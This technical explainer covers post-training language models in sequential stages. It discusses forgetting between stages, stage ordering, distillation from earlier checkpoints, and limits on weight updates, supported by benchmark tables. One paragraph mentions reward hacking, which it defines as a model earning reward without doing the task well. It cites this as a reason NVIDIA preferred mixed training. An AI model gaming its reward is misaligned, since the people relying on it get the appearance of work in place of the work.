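The stages run from general to specialized so that generic habits don't overwrite specialized skills. Starting with RLHF also helped the later stages by making responses shorter and less repetitive, which left more room for useful reasoning within the length limit. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 10.5 points on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, during an RLHF stage that contained no such problems.

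### Scores after each stage

The table tracks the 8-billion-parameter model that can answer either immediately or after a long chain of reasoning. ArenaHard uses a language model to judge open-ended answers, IFEval checks whether the model follows rules such as word limits, and SWE-bench Verified tests it on real software bugs. The model reasoned before answering on every test except IFEval.

| Test | SFT | RLHF | Instructions | Math | Code | Software repair |
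|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard | 70.0 | 90.1 | 88.0 | 87.0 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| IFEval | 70.8 | 50.1 | 90.4 | 92.1 | 90.7 | 90.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 81.9 | 80.5 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 56.7 | 67.2 | 66.7 | 67.4 | 71.5 | 71.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 26.1 | 28.2 | 28.3 | 30.6 | 31.6 | 37.2 |

The model mostly kept the skills it learned in each stage through the later ones. The final model scored 2.2 points lower on ArenaHard than it had after RLHF and 1.8 points lower on AIME than it had after the math stage, and it lost less than half a point on IFEval and LiveCodeBench. There was no jointly trained model for comparison, so these results don't show whether training in sequence worked better than training on a mixture.

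The big exception is the fall in IFEval during RLHF, from 70.8 to 50.1. Wang and colleagues expect forgetting when a new reward sharply conflicts with an old one, especially if the prompts are similar. For example, one stage might reward brevity and another detailed steps. Here the RLHF prompts resembled those in IFEval, and the reward model favored qualities that people like, which can conflict with strict constraints. The next stage raised the score to 90.4 by training instruction following directly, so the recovery is not evidence that the skill taught in SFT had survived.

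The conflict also runs the other way. A rule that checks only whether a summary stays under 300 words gives full marks to a bad summary, and in early experiments this kind of reward lowered ArenaHard scores. For the model with two modes, the team trained instruction following only in the mode without reasoning. For models that always reason, it combined the two rewards:

reward = 1 + σ(z) if the response obeys the instructions, and 0 otherwise

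Here z is the reward model's score, measured in standard deviations from the average for that prompt, and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. A response that follows the rules gets 1.5 if its quality is average and 1.73 if it is one standard deviation better. A response that breaks the rules gets 0, however well written it is. Even so, ArenaHard scores fell by 3.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model and by 2.9 for the larger one.

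The math stage also included a little replay. After each pass, the team dropped problems that the model always solved, since the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. Each dropped problem had a 1 percent chance of returning, in case the model forgot how to solve it.

### Instruction following moves to the front

Three months later, NVIDIA changed the order. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for any one token. They began with instruction following, then ran a mixed stage, a distillation stage to recover performance lost in earlier stages, RLHF, and separate stages for long documents, code and software engineering. They write that the best order is "not a universal constant" and depends on how the model behaves.

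The argument for moving instruction-following training before RLHF is that it lowered human-preference scores, but RLHF could raise them again afterwards with a negligible effect on instruction following. The first stage could therefore train only for instruction following, without a reward model to protect the quality of the prose. It brought the score on IFBench, a harder test of instruction following, to 83.1 percent, and the finished model still scored 82.9 percent.

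With the first Nemotron-Cascade, putting instruction following before RLHF had given much worse results. The second model changed more than the order, though. Its reward model reasons about a pair of responses before scoring them, which Wang and colleagues had suggested might help with strict instructions. Its RLHF stage lasted about 30 steps instead of about 800 and added a KL penalty. Any of these changes could have made RLHF less harmful to instruction following, so a developer who copied only the new order might not get the same result.

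RLHF could still do lasting damage. When Yang, Liu and colleagues ran it in both reasoning and non-reasoning modes, training converged better and some scores rose slightly, but instruction following fell so far that the model could not fully regain what the earlier stage had taught. They give no figures for this loss. The first Nemotron-Cascade had also used both modes in RLHF, but it trained instruction following afterward. Because the new order puts that training before RLHF, the team limited RLHF to the reasoning mode.

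### Forgetting and stiffness

An earlier stage can also make a later one less effective. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, call this rigidity. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on chat and mathematics in both orders, with two passes over each dataset, and compared these models with ones trained on only chat or only mathematics. The chat score is the average of three test scores, one of which can be negative.

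| Training | Math | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Math only | 61.3 | 3.3 |
| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 |
| Math, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 |
| Chat, then math | 60.4 | 41.0 |
| Mixed equally | 58.9 | 38.0 |

Training on math after chat lowered the model's chat score by 6.9 points, which is ordinary forgetting. When math came first, the later chat training lowered the math score by only 1.3 points, but the chat score ended 9.6 points below that of the model trained on chat alone. Forgetting can't explain this gap because chat was the last stage, so the math stage must have made chat harder to learn.

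Cai and colleagues attribute this to entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Math training usually lowers entropy and chat training raises it. A model with low entropy writes similar responses to the same prompt, which leaves fewer alternatives for reinforcement learning to reinforce. They therefore recommend training first on domains that keep entropy high, which would put chat before math.

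In the same paper, the recommended order of chat before math worked better for Qwen but was clearly worse on average for Llama 3.1 8B. Chat training alone gave Llama a chat score of 29.2, and the math stage that followed lowered it to −0.1. Training on math first left Llama with a chat score of 31.0 and a math score of 32.1, compared with a math score of 36.0 in the recommended order.

The length of the later stage also affects how much of the earlier skill is lost. After four passes of chat training, two passes of math training left Qwen at 61.6 in math and 47.2 in chat. Four passes of math left it at 60.0 and 40.3, so the extra training lowered the chat score without improving math.

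Adding a third stage, for instruction following, produced the most extreme result. The final math score was 59.9 when the order was chat, math, instructions, but 0.9 when math came before chat, although that order gave a higher score for general knowledge and logic. The format of the answers may partly explain why math collapsed while the other score did not. In preliminary runs that rewarded only correct math answers, the math score dropped drastically during the later chat stage. Requiring the model to mark its reasoning and its final response in a fixed order prevented this.

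### Mathematics before science

Chat and math training can conflict because chat answers are rewarded according to a reward model's score and math answers for being correct. Order can also matter when every reward is for a correct answer. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles, using 5,000 problems from each. The table shows, in percentage points, how far the final score in each domain was above or below that of a model trained on that domain alone.

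| Order | First skill | Second skill |
|---|---|---|
| Math, then science | +0.5 | +2.5 |
| Science, then math | −12.9 | −5.0 |
| Logic, then science | −5.1 | −0.2 |
| Science, then logic | −0.8 | −7.6 |

Training on math and then science improved both skills, while the reverse order hurt both. Science training hurt logic performance whichever came first. Training on the other domains had little effect on puzzle performance, but puzzle training lowered math scores by 3 to 4 points in either order.

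Three domains can be trained in six orders. For math, science and logic, average accuracy ranged from 56.3 percent (science, math, logic) to 70.0 percent (logic, math, science). Every order with math before science scored higher than every order with the reverse, and the same was true when puzzles replaced logic.

Yang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain these effects. Answer format may again play a part. The untrained model scored only about 10 percent on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing should give 25 percent, so many of its answers must have been unusable. Science training would teach the model to choose an option, and a later math stage, in which it writes out its own answers, could weaken that habit. After science and then math, the model scored 25.4 percent, about the same as guessing.

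### Damage through shared neurons

In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) examined the model's internals to find why it lost earlier skills. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. The math score was 66.5 after the mathematics stage, then fell to 59.9 after question answering and 57.7 after creative writing. The code score fell by only about 2 points, and the question answering score ended where it had been after the question answering stage.

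The gradients for math and question answering were nearly at right angles during mixed training, so their inner product was close to zero. By the usual first-order estimate, a small step on one should hardly affect the other. But that estimate is least informative when the model has just mastered the old skill. For a change δ in the weights, the change in the old loss is approximately

g_old · δ + ½ · δᵀHδ

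where H describes how the old loss curves around the current weights. At the bottom of a valley g_old is zero, and the curvature alone determines the damage. In the toy model with weights u and v, skill A starts out perfect, so its gradient is zero and the first term predicts no harm from training on B. Yet moving u from 1 to 3 raises A's loss from 0 to 2, all of it from the second term.

The stages also changed mostly different neurons. Among the tenth of neurons that training on each domain changed most, the overlap between any two domains was below 19 percent of their combined set. But the model used many of the same neurons to produce answers in math and question answering. The overlap between the most active tenth of neurons in each was 51.5 percent, while creative writing shared less than 30 percent with any other domain. A stage can therefore damage a skill by changing a few neurons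 that the skill relies on, even if the prompts look different. Keeping prompts apart, as the Nemotron-Cascade team did, reduces direct conflict between rewards but can't rule out this interference.

### What mixing the domains achieves

Mixed training had the highest average in both of the three-domain comparisons by Yang, Wang and colleagues. With math, science and logic, it averaged 71.9 percent, against 70.0 percent for training in the best order. It also removes the need to find the best order, which matters more as stages are added, since five stages can be ordered in 120 ways. But its math score was 80.4 percent, below the 82.8 percent from math training alone. Its logic score was 95.4 percent, against 88.1 percent from logic training alone, but this apparent gain is doubtful because the logic-only model scored 97.7 percent in the paper's training records.

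Other studies also find that mixing domains can weaken results in some of them. Ding and colleagues report that a jointly trained model did worse at math than a math specialist, and *One Step, One Lead* (2026) reports that GRPO on a mix of four domains did much worse in some of them than separate training. Cai and colleagues found that even a mixture with 90 percent math did not match training on math alone.

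They trace this to conflicting gradients and correct for it. When the inner product of the two gradients is negative, they remove from each the part that opposes the other:

g_math′ = g_math − (g_math · g_chat / ‖g_chat‖²) · g_chat

and likewise for chat. Suppose g_math is (2, 0) and g_chat is (−1, 1). Their sum is (1, 1), which is at right angles to g_chat, so a small step along it improves math and does nothing for chat. The corrected gradients are (1, 1) and (0, 1). A step along their sum, (1, 2), improves both. Applied separately within each part of the network, the correction raised Qwen's overall average from 40.4 to 44.9 and Llama's from 25.9 to 30.2. Applying it to the whole gradient at once did nearly as well, with 44.2 and 30.1.

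*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that training agents in five environments one after another worked about as well as training them in all five together. The agents forgot more of what they had learned in ALFWorld and SearchQA, two environments to which training in the others transferred poorly.

NVIDIA's teams have disagreed about whether to train on tasks in stages or all at once. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), from the same month as the first Nemotron-Cascade, reports that training on all tasks simultaneously was more stable than the company's earlier staged approach, better overall and less prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task well. It gives no scores for a staged alternative. Nemotron-Cascade 2, which was trained in stages, allows a rough comparison because it started from the same pretrained model as the smallest Nemotron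 3. It scored 82.9 on IFBench against the Nemotron 3 model's 71.5, and 87.2 on LiveCodeBench against 68.3. But it also had different SFT data and a distillation stage, so the gap can't be attributed to staged training alone.

Later pipelines combine the approaches. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a large mixed stage, intended to prevent regressions, followed by separate stages for software engineering and RLHF. Software engineering is separate because its long tasks would slow down everything else. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes adding RLHF to the mixed stage and scoring each response with the checker or reward model for its task. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the Chinese developer MiniMax mixes reasoning, coding, agent tasks and general requests in every stage but gradually raises the share of coding and agent tasks.

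### Losses that a later stage can repair

A developer who trains in sequence can tolerate a loss if a short later stage will reverse it. Ding and colleagues ended their sequence with a short second math stage, which raised the math score from 57.7 to 66.0, close to its earlier peak. The average over all four domains rose from 64.2 to 66.4, and nearly all of that gain came from math, so the repair did little harm elsewhere. Undoing a small, selected part of the question-answering update recovered 57 percent of the math loss from that stage without any further training.

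Such a repair depends on the developer noticing the loss and still having suitable prompts and a reward for the skill. It also has to leave the newer skills intact. The math stage that followed chat in Llama did not do this, since it improved math but erased nearly all of the chat score. A short chat stage afterwards might have restored chat, but it could also have undone some of the improvement in math.

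The size of the damage in each direction is therefore a better guide than a general rule about which domains go first. If instruction training harms conversation but RLHF hardly harms instruction following, instruction training should come first. If RLHF seriously harms instruction following, as it did in the first Nemotron-Cascade, the model needs a stage of instruction training afterwards. Pairwise tests on a small model can suggest an order, but because Qwen and Llama differ, a developer has to repeat the tests on the model it intends to train.

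When two rewards favor different responses to the same prompt, reordering the stages or mixing them does not resolve the conflict. Training in sequence leaves the model with the behavior that the last reward favors, and mixing produces a compromise. The developer has to change the rewards or add a cue to the prompt that indicates which behavior applies. Nemotron-Cascade changed the rewards, counting good writing only in responses that obeyed the instructions. When the rewards are compatible and the damage comes from shared neurons, one set of weights may serve both skills, and mixed training or a short return to the older domain has a better chance of finding it.

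## Distilling earlier checkpoints back into the latest model

A short return to an older domain works only if the developer has a reward that detects the skill. A developer who saved a checkpoint from before the loss can use that checkpoint instead. In on-policy distillation, the latest model (the student) writes responses, and another model (the teacher) supplies a score for every token. One training step goes like this:

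1. Draw a prompt from a domain that the student should recover, and let the student write a response.
2. Pick the teacher for that domain, for example the earlier checkpoint that did best on it.
3. Run the teacher over the student's response to get the probability it gives to each token the student chose, considering the text before that token.
4. Compute an advantage for each token, and make tokens with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable.

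The advantage is

advantage = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, the advantage is ln(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1, so training makes the token more probable. Swapping the two probabilities changes the advantage to about −1.1, which makes the token less probable. The advantage is zero when the student and teacher agree, so the updates shrink as the student approaches the teacher. Its average over tokens sampled from the student is −KL(student‖teacher), so training minimizes the reverse KL.

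Distillation gives every token its own score, so unlike GRPO, it doesn't need to compare several responses to the same prompt. The student can also learn from prompts on which it always fails.

### Old samples and old weights

Replaying stored top samples also carries a skill from an old version of the model to a new one, but only through text that the old version happened to write. Zhang (2026) explains in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* that a model trained on such text learns to continue another model's text, whereas in use it has to continue its own, including its mistakes. On-policy distillation instead trains the new version on text it writes itself, which the old version scores as the teacher. However, the teacher's probabilities can be unreliable on text it might never have written.

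Distillation also avoids the selection step that replay depends on. In the earlier example with a slightly biased reward model, replay could not restore the original 90 percent share of rhymed poems. Distilling from the SFT checkpoint on requests for verse would train the model toward that share. It would also copy the checkpoint's faults, since no filter removes the bad poems. The developer also has to store the old weights and run the old model during training, while replay needs only a file of text.

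A skill that has almost vanished is hard to recover this way. Suppose that at the end of a line the teacher gives rhyming words a total probability of t = 0.5, and the student gives them s = 0.01. The student picks a rhyming word about once in 100 tries, with an advantage of about 3.9. In the other 99 cases the advantage is about −0.7, which makes the chosen word less probable without indicating that a rhyme should replace it. If we treat this as a choice between two outcomes, the average push on the log-odds of rhyming is

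s(1 − s) · [ ln(t/s) − ln((1 − t)/(1 − s)) ] ≈ 0.0099 · 4.60 ≈ 0.045

SFT on poems written by the teacher would have a strength of t − s = 0.49, about 11 times as strong. If the student still rhymed 20 percent of the time, the two strengths would be 0.22 and 0.30. Distillation from an old checkpoint therefore works much better if the developer starts before the skill is nearly gone.

### Two pipelines that reuse their own checkpoints

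*GLM-5* (2026) describes a 744-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. After SFT, the model went through reinforcement learning on reasoning, then on agent tasks, then on general requests. Because optimizing one objective after another can gradually degrade earlier skills, the team ended the pipeline with on-policy cross-stage distillation. The final checkpoints of earlier stages served as teachers, and the prompts came from each teacher's reinforcement learning data. The student generated one response per prompt, with 1,024 in each batch. The team's description of this stage doesn't include before-and-after scores, so it doesn't show how much the student recovered.

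Nemotron-Cascade 2 provides such scores. Yang, Liu and colleagues placed distillation in the middle of their pipeline, after the instruction-following stage and the mixed stage. They had noticed that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards often shortened the model's reasoning and made its output less varied, which could hurt its mathematics. They used three teachers:

- For mathematics, the initial SFT checkpoint, which was already strong at it.
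- For human preferences, a checkpoint made by applying RLHF to that SFT checkpoint on a separate branch.
- For the remaining domains, a checkpoint from the two reinforcement learning stages just completed.

All three teachers descend from the same SFT checkpoint as the student, so they share its vocabulary and write similarly. Each update used 128 prompts with four responses each, and training usually converged within 40 to 50 updates. The table compares distillation with RLHF from the same starting point on the two parts of ArenaHard v2.

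| Method | Steps | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| RLHF | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| RLHF | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| On-policy distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

Distillation transferred the preference teacher's skill quickly, but the 52 steps don't include the teacher's own training, which involved RLHF. Much of the gain is probably new skill rather than recovered skill, because the teacher had learned from a preference reward that the student had not yet been trained on.

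Mathematics is a clearer case of recovery because the teacher was an earlier checkpoint of the student. In a comparison using only math prompts, the student started at 89.9 on AIME 2025 and reached 92.0 within 30 steps of distillation, matching the teacher. GRPO brought the student to 91.0 after 25 steps. Both the initial drop in score and the difference between the methods were small.

This stage came in the middle, but the four stages after it did not undo its work. The finished model scored 92.4 on AIME 2025, 88.2 on hard prompts and 78.7 on creative writing. Gains from distillation may not always last through later training. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning* found that on-policy distillation made models better at harder versions of an arithmetic game, but this advantage did not reliably last through later reinforcement learning.

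### Many specialists and a frozen copy of the student

Instead of recovering skills from earlier stages, a developer can train a specialist for each domain on its own branch. No specialist's skill then has to survive another domain's stage, but it still has to survive the final distillation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes merging more than ten specialists into one student in this way. The training minimizes a weighted sum of reverse KLs, one for each specialist:

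Σ wᵢ · KL(student‖specialist i)

At every position, DeepSeek compares the probabilities that the student and teacher give to each token in the vocabulary, because it found that scoring only the chosen token gives noisy updates and often makes training unstable. In the rhyming example, the student would learn about rhyming words every time it reached the end of a line, not just the one time in 100 when it picked one. But the vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, so a response of 10,000 tokens involves over a billion teacher probabilities. To avoid storing them all, DeepSeek saves the teacher's last internal representation at each position and recomputes the probabilities from it when needed.

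By contrast, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that comparing probabilities over the full vocabulary, or over only the most likely tokens, did not improve results and lowered scores on some agent tests. NVIDIA suspects that a teacher's full set of probabilities is unreliable on text the teacher would rarely write. NVIDIA calls these trials preliminary, and DeepSeek explains its choice without comparing scores, so it is still unclear which method is better.

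Nemotron 3 Ultra also had more than ten teachers, and NVIDIA ran the distillation in two passes. After the first pass, it trained new specialists starting from the distilled model, then combined them with teachers from the first pass for the second. For areas without a specialist, the teacher was the student's own checkpoint from before distillation.

At first such a self-teacher has no effect, because it is identical to the student and every advantage is zero. If updates for other domains then lower the student's probability for a token from 0.5 to 0.25, that token's advantage becomes ln 2, or about 0.69, which pushes the probability back up. The self-teacher therefore works like a KL penalty computed on prompts for older skills, which the usual penalty leaves out.

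*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports that 5 percent of prompts went to a self-teacher in the first distillation stage of the Super model's training, and 10 percent in the second. A self-teacher can preserve a skill only at the level the student had when distillation began. If an earlier stage has already damaged the skill, the teacher has to be an older checkpoint.

### How much of the teacher's skill the student gets

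The next table shows selected results for Nemotron 3 Ultra. The last column is the share of the gap between student and specialist that two passes of distillation closed. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult academic questions, which the model answered without tools.

| Test | Before | After | Specialist | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (computer tasks) | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 172.7% |
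| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 88.1% |
| IFBench (instructions) | 78.4 | 81.7 | 83.0 | 71.7% |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 87.4 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 32.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 16.9% |

The student overtook its teacher on computer tasks, possibly because it also learned from the specialist for office work. It learned very little on Humanity's Last Exam. NVIDIA points out that the reasoning specialist had trained on a large amount of text from another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The student rarely wrote that kind of reasoning, so the teacher had few examples of it to reward.

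NVIDIA tried to close this distance with a brief round of SFT on data similar to the teachers' before distillation. With this step, the student scored 46.7 instead of 35.3 on GDPval, a test of office work, but its score on Humanity's Last Exam hardly changed (26.7 against 26.3). An earlier checkpoint of the same model usually writes more like the student than a specialist trained on outside text does, so forgotten skills may be easier to recover than these figures suggest.

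*Agentic-OPD* (2026) tests recovery from earlier checkpoints more directly. In five domains of agent tasks, earlier checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run solved many tasks that the selected best checkpoint missed. Li and colleagues had found the same pattern in mathematics, but their remedy was to draw answers from eight checkpoints every time. *Agentic-OPD* uses the old checkpoints as frozen teachers, so only one model is needed afterwards. It chooses teachers based on what the student still gets wrong and distills only on the student's failed attempts at problems where the teacher does better. An old checkpoint can therefore be useful even if its overall accuracy is lower. The resulting model beat GRPO on average in all five domains, but it recovered only part of what the old checkpoints could do and got worse at some tasks.

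A student can recover much more of some teachers' skills than others', depending on how the teachers were trained. In *No Pain, More Gain*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained five specialists from one 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, using SFT for medicine, law and tool use, and reinforcement learning for finance and instruction following. Ordinary distillation raised the finance score from 59.1 to 74.3, close to the specialist's 75.0. It raised the tool-use score only from 5.3 to 7.9, although the specialist scored 66.7. On average, the student recovered 42.8 percent of the specialists' gains.

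Their remedy adds part of a specialist's weight changes directly to the student, which starts as an equal average of the five specialists. After every 25 updates of distillation, the method tests the student in each domain. Where the student has recovered 60 percent or less of the specialist's gain, the method adds 0.3 times the difference between the specialist's weights and the original model's. This raised average recovery to 86.9 percent and the tool-use score to 69.3, above the specialist's. In medicine, the student still recovered only about 63 percent of the specialist's gain. Spreading the additions over the distillation worked best. Making the same total additions before distillation gave an average recovery of 79.0 percent, and making them after ordinary distillation gave only 23.3 percent.

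Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, found similar problems with six specialists that had moved far from a shared 35-billion-parameter model. The specialists scored only 3.57 points higher than the student on average. Ordinary distillation recovered 30.0 percent of that gain, iterative merging 79.8 percent, and their own method 97.0 percent, so the last two differ by only 0.62 points. Their method also starts from an average of the models, then trains on prompts that the specialist answers correctly and the student doesn't, gives each specialist equal weight, and adds a self-teacher. Ordinary distillation even lowered the score on business tasks for agents from 72.90 to 69.26, although the specialist scored 74.56.

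### A cheaper alternative with a different cost

If an old checkpoint still has a skill, a developer can also generate new responses with it and fine-tune the student on the correct ones. This amounts to replay with fresh samples. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of SFT with on-policy distillation on models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, tuning the learning rate separately for each method.

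When the specialists were the same size as the student and came from the same checkpoint, SFT and distillation recovered almost the same share of the specialists' gains. For Qwen3-8B, with specialists in mathematics, instruction following and database work, SFT recovered 98.2 percent and distillation 97.9 percent. Distillation used 14.8 times as many GPU-hours, 383 against 26. In a second setting with three kinds of agent task, it used 23.1 times as many. Most of distillation's time went into generating the student's responses. These figures exclude the one-time computation needed to generate the teachers' responses for SFT.

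Xie and colleagues also reran four published comparisons in which on-policy distillation had beaten SFT. In one, distillation originally scored 31.2 and SFT scored 25.7. With a better learning rate and only correct responses in the SFT data, the scores were 32.6 and 32.1. The gap narrowed in all four comparisons. Better baselines had similarly eliminated the lead of methods that mix SFT with reinforcement learning.

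Distillation did better at protecting other skills. Across four models and both settings, scores in domains that no specialist covered fell by 2.5 points on average with distillation and by 3.6 points with SFT. The difference became much larger when 8-billion-parameter specialists taught a 1.7-billion-parameter student:

| Specialists | Method | Specialists' gain recovered | Change in other domains |
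|---|---|---|---|
| Math, instructions, databases | SFT | 92.5% | −9.2 points |
| Math, instructions, databases | Distillation | 77.4% | −2.3 points |
| Three kinds of agent task | SFT | 99.3% | −14.8 points |
| Three kinds of agent task | Distillation | 73.3% | −3.3 points |

SFT moved the student closer to the large teachers but did more damage elsewhere. This agrees with the calculation for rhyme, in which SFT pushes hard toward text the student would hardly ever write, while reverse KL pushes weakly. An earlier checkpoint has the same size and origin as the student, so the first set of results better indicates how to recover a forgotten skill. In those results, the choice is between slightly better protection and a much lower cost. But SFT doesn't always recover more when teacher and student differ a lot. With the specialists that Liang and colleagues used, SFT on correct responses recovered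 only 10.7 percent of the gains, less than any of the on-policy methods.

### Skills that the prompts leave out

A student model can nearly match its teachers on the training domains and still lose ability just outside them. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained math specialists from Qwen3-8B on three datasets and distilled each back into the original model. The students reached 97.1 percent of their teachers' scores on two easier math tests, but scored 8.56 points below the original model on three sets of harder competition problems.

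The specialists had lost 11.43 points on the harder problems, so the students could have learned the weakness from them. To check this, Wang, Zhou and colleagues used the much larger Qwen3-32B as the teacher, which outscored the student on most of the tests. The students still ended 2.96 points below their starting point on the harder problems, so a capable teacher was not enough to prevent the loss when the prompts covered too little.

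Distillation may also improve two skills without making the student better at tasks that need both. One student learned from a teacher for code and another for long documents, and it improved at both skills. But its score on questions about long pieces of code stayed at 44.0 percent, while the teachers scored 50.0 and 58.0 percent.

Broader prompts helped. When 90 percent of the training prompts came from GSM8K and 10 percent from another dataset, OpenR1, with Qwen3-32B as the teacher, the student beat its starting point on all five math tests. In another experiment, one of the math specialists supervised the math prompts while the original model supervised added coding prompts. This raised the AIME 2025 score from 60.8 to 67.5, above the starting model's 65.8, and lowered the GSM8K score by only 0.18 points. A frozen copy can thus sometimes protect a skill that its prompts don't exercise,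 but not reliably, since only five of the eight scores outside the training domain improved.

An outsider who has damaged an open-weight model's general abilities by fine-tuning it can use the same approach. *Recovering General Capabilities via Uncertainty-Calibrated Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) addresses this case, where the original training data are unavailable. Teachers can supply the missing answers, but the outsider still has to find suitable prompts. *CFA* (2026) argues that methods against forgetting generally assume access to inputs that represent the skills to be protected, and that nobody can list in advance everything a deployed model can do.

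Distillation can easily miss a rarely requested skill, such as writing rhymed verse. If one request in 10,000 asks for a poem, a random sample of user prompts the size of the one in Nemotron-Cascade 2's distillation stage (52 updates of 128 prompts) would contain fewer than one such request on average. The developer would also need a teacher checkpoint that can still write rhymed verse. Yang, Liu and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the best validation results in each category. Without a test for verse, this method could easily select a checkpoint that had already lost the skill.

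## Limiting how far an update can move the model

A developer who has no prompts for the skills at risk can instead limit how much a new round changes the model. The limit can apply to the weights during training, to the weights after training, or to the model's outputs.

### Elastic weight consolidation

The classic method treats each weight as if a spring tied it to its old value, with stiffer springs for the weights that matter most to the old task. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, call it elastic weight consolidation, or EWC. Training on the new task minimizes

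new loss + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task and λ sets the overall strength. Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information on the old task, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities react to a small change in that weight. It is the same sensitivity that determines KL on old prompts, so for small changes the penalty is roughly λ times that KL. EWC needs the old data only once, to compute F when the old task ends.

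EWC assumes that a good solution for the new task lies close to the old weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues consider this likely in large networks, where many settings of the weights perform equally well. In the toy model, skill A needs u + v = 2, and the weights start at u = 1 and v = 1. Suppose a new skill needs u + w = 3, where w starts at 0 and has no effect on A. Ordinary training raises u and w by 1 each, which breaks A. EWC holds u in place and lets w rise to 2, so the model has both skills.

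The penalty also treats every weight separately, which fails for the original skill B (u = 3). Skill A is equally sensitive to u and v, so EWC holds both near 1. With λ = 1, u stops at 2 and v stays at 1, which leaves both skills off by 1. Lowering v while raising u would have preserved A, but EWC penalizes the change in v as further damage. A penalty that included the interaction between u and v would lead to u = 3 and v = −1, which satisfies both skills. However, it would need a number for every pair of weights, which is infeasible for a model with billions of weights.

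Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a small network on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally protected the first task but left too little freedom to learn the second, whereas elastic weight consolidation (EWC) allowed the network to do both. They also trained agents on ten Atari games in turn, scored so that human-level play on all ten would total 10. Without EWC the total stayed below 1, while agents with EWC learned several games. Those agents returned to the games repeatedly and kept a separate short-term memory for each, so they did not rely on the penalty alone. The original paper derived the penalty for only two tasks, and later work questioned its use for more than two, according to the review *Towards continual task learning in artificial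 neural networks* (2021).

### Averaging old and new weights

A developer can also train without restraint and then go part of the way back:

θ_average = (1 − α) · θ_old + α · θ_new

In the toy model, averaging the old weights (1, 1) and the weights after training on B (3, 1) gives (2, 1), the same compromise that EWC reached. Both skills are off by 1. Since each loss is half the squared error, the total loss is 1, compared with 2 for either the old weights or the weights after training on B. Averaging can work well partly because two moderate errors can produce a smaller total loss than one large error.

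*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* compared weight averaging with other ways of limiting change to the model, using OpenLLaMA-3B after SFT and repeated rejection sampling for helpfulness and harmlessness. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept getting worse, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell. Early stopping, penalties on weight changes, low-rank adapters and a penalty for departing from the old model's outputs all reduced these losses but also lowered the reward. Averaging also lowered the reward, but it gave a better combination of reward and old skills than nearly all the other methods.

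Model averaging also beat replay of pretraining text on two of three benchmarks. The replay used up to four times as much text as the RLHF data, but that was still only about 0.01 percent of the pretraining data. Averaging only the lower layers improved both the reward and the old skills, which led to a version with a separate averaging ratio α for each part of the network.

Later tests were less favorable. *CFA* applied averaging to Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model, after reinforcement learning had raised its score on the MRCL navigation task from 3.5 to 78.7 percent. The averaged model scored only 19.9 percent on that task with α at 0.4, and 71.5 percent with α at 0.6. At 0.6, its score on CountBenchQA, a test of counting objects in pictures, was still 10 percent below the original model's.

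With α at 0.5, the averaged model scored 38.3 on RealWorldQA, a benchmark of questions about real-world scenes, while the original model scored 58.4 and the trained one 59.2. Performance does not always change smoothly between two sets of weights, so averaging can damage a skill that both models have, and a developer has to test the averaged model itself.

Thede and colleagues trained medium-sized Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on legal data with SFT, then merged each one with its starting checkpoint. They used the TIES method and kept only a tenth of the weight changes. Giving the fine-tuned weights more influence improved legal performance but increased forgetting. Harmon and colleagues also found that merging did not reliably reduce forgetting in the models they studied.

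### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes an old weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

W_new = W + B · A

If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096. Together they contain 131,072 trainable weights, less than 1 percent of the 16.8 million in W. The rank limits how many independent directions the update can take, but not how far the model moves in any of them. Nothing prevents the update from changing the model in directions that old skills depend on.

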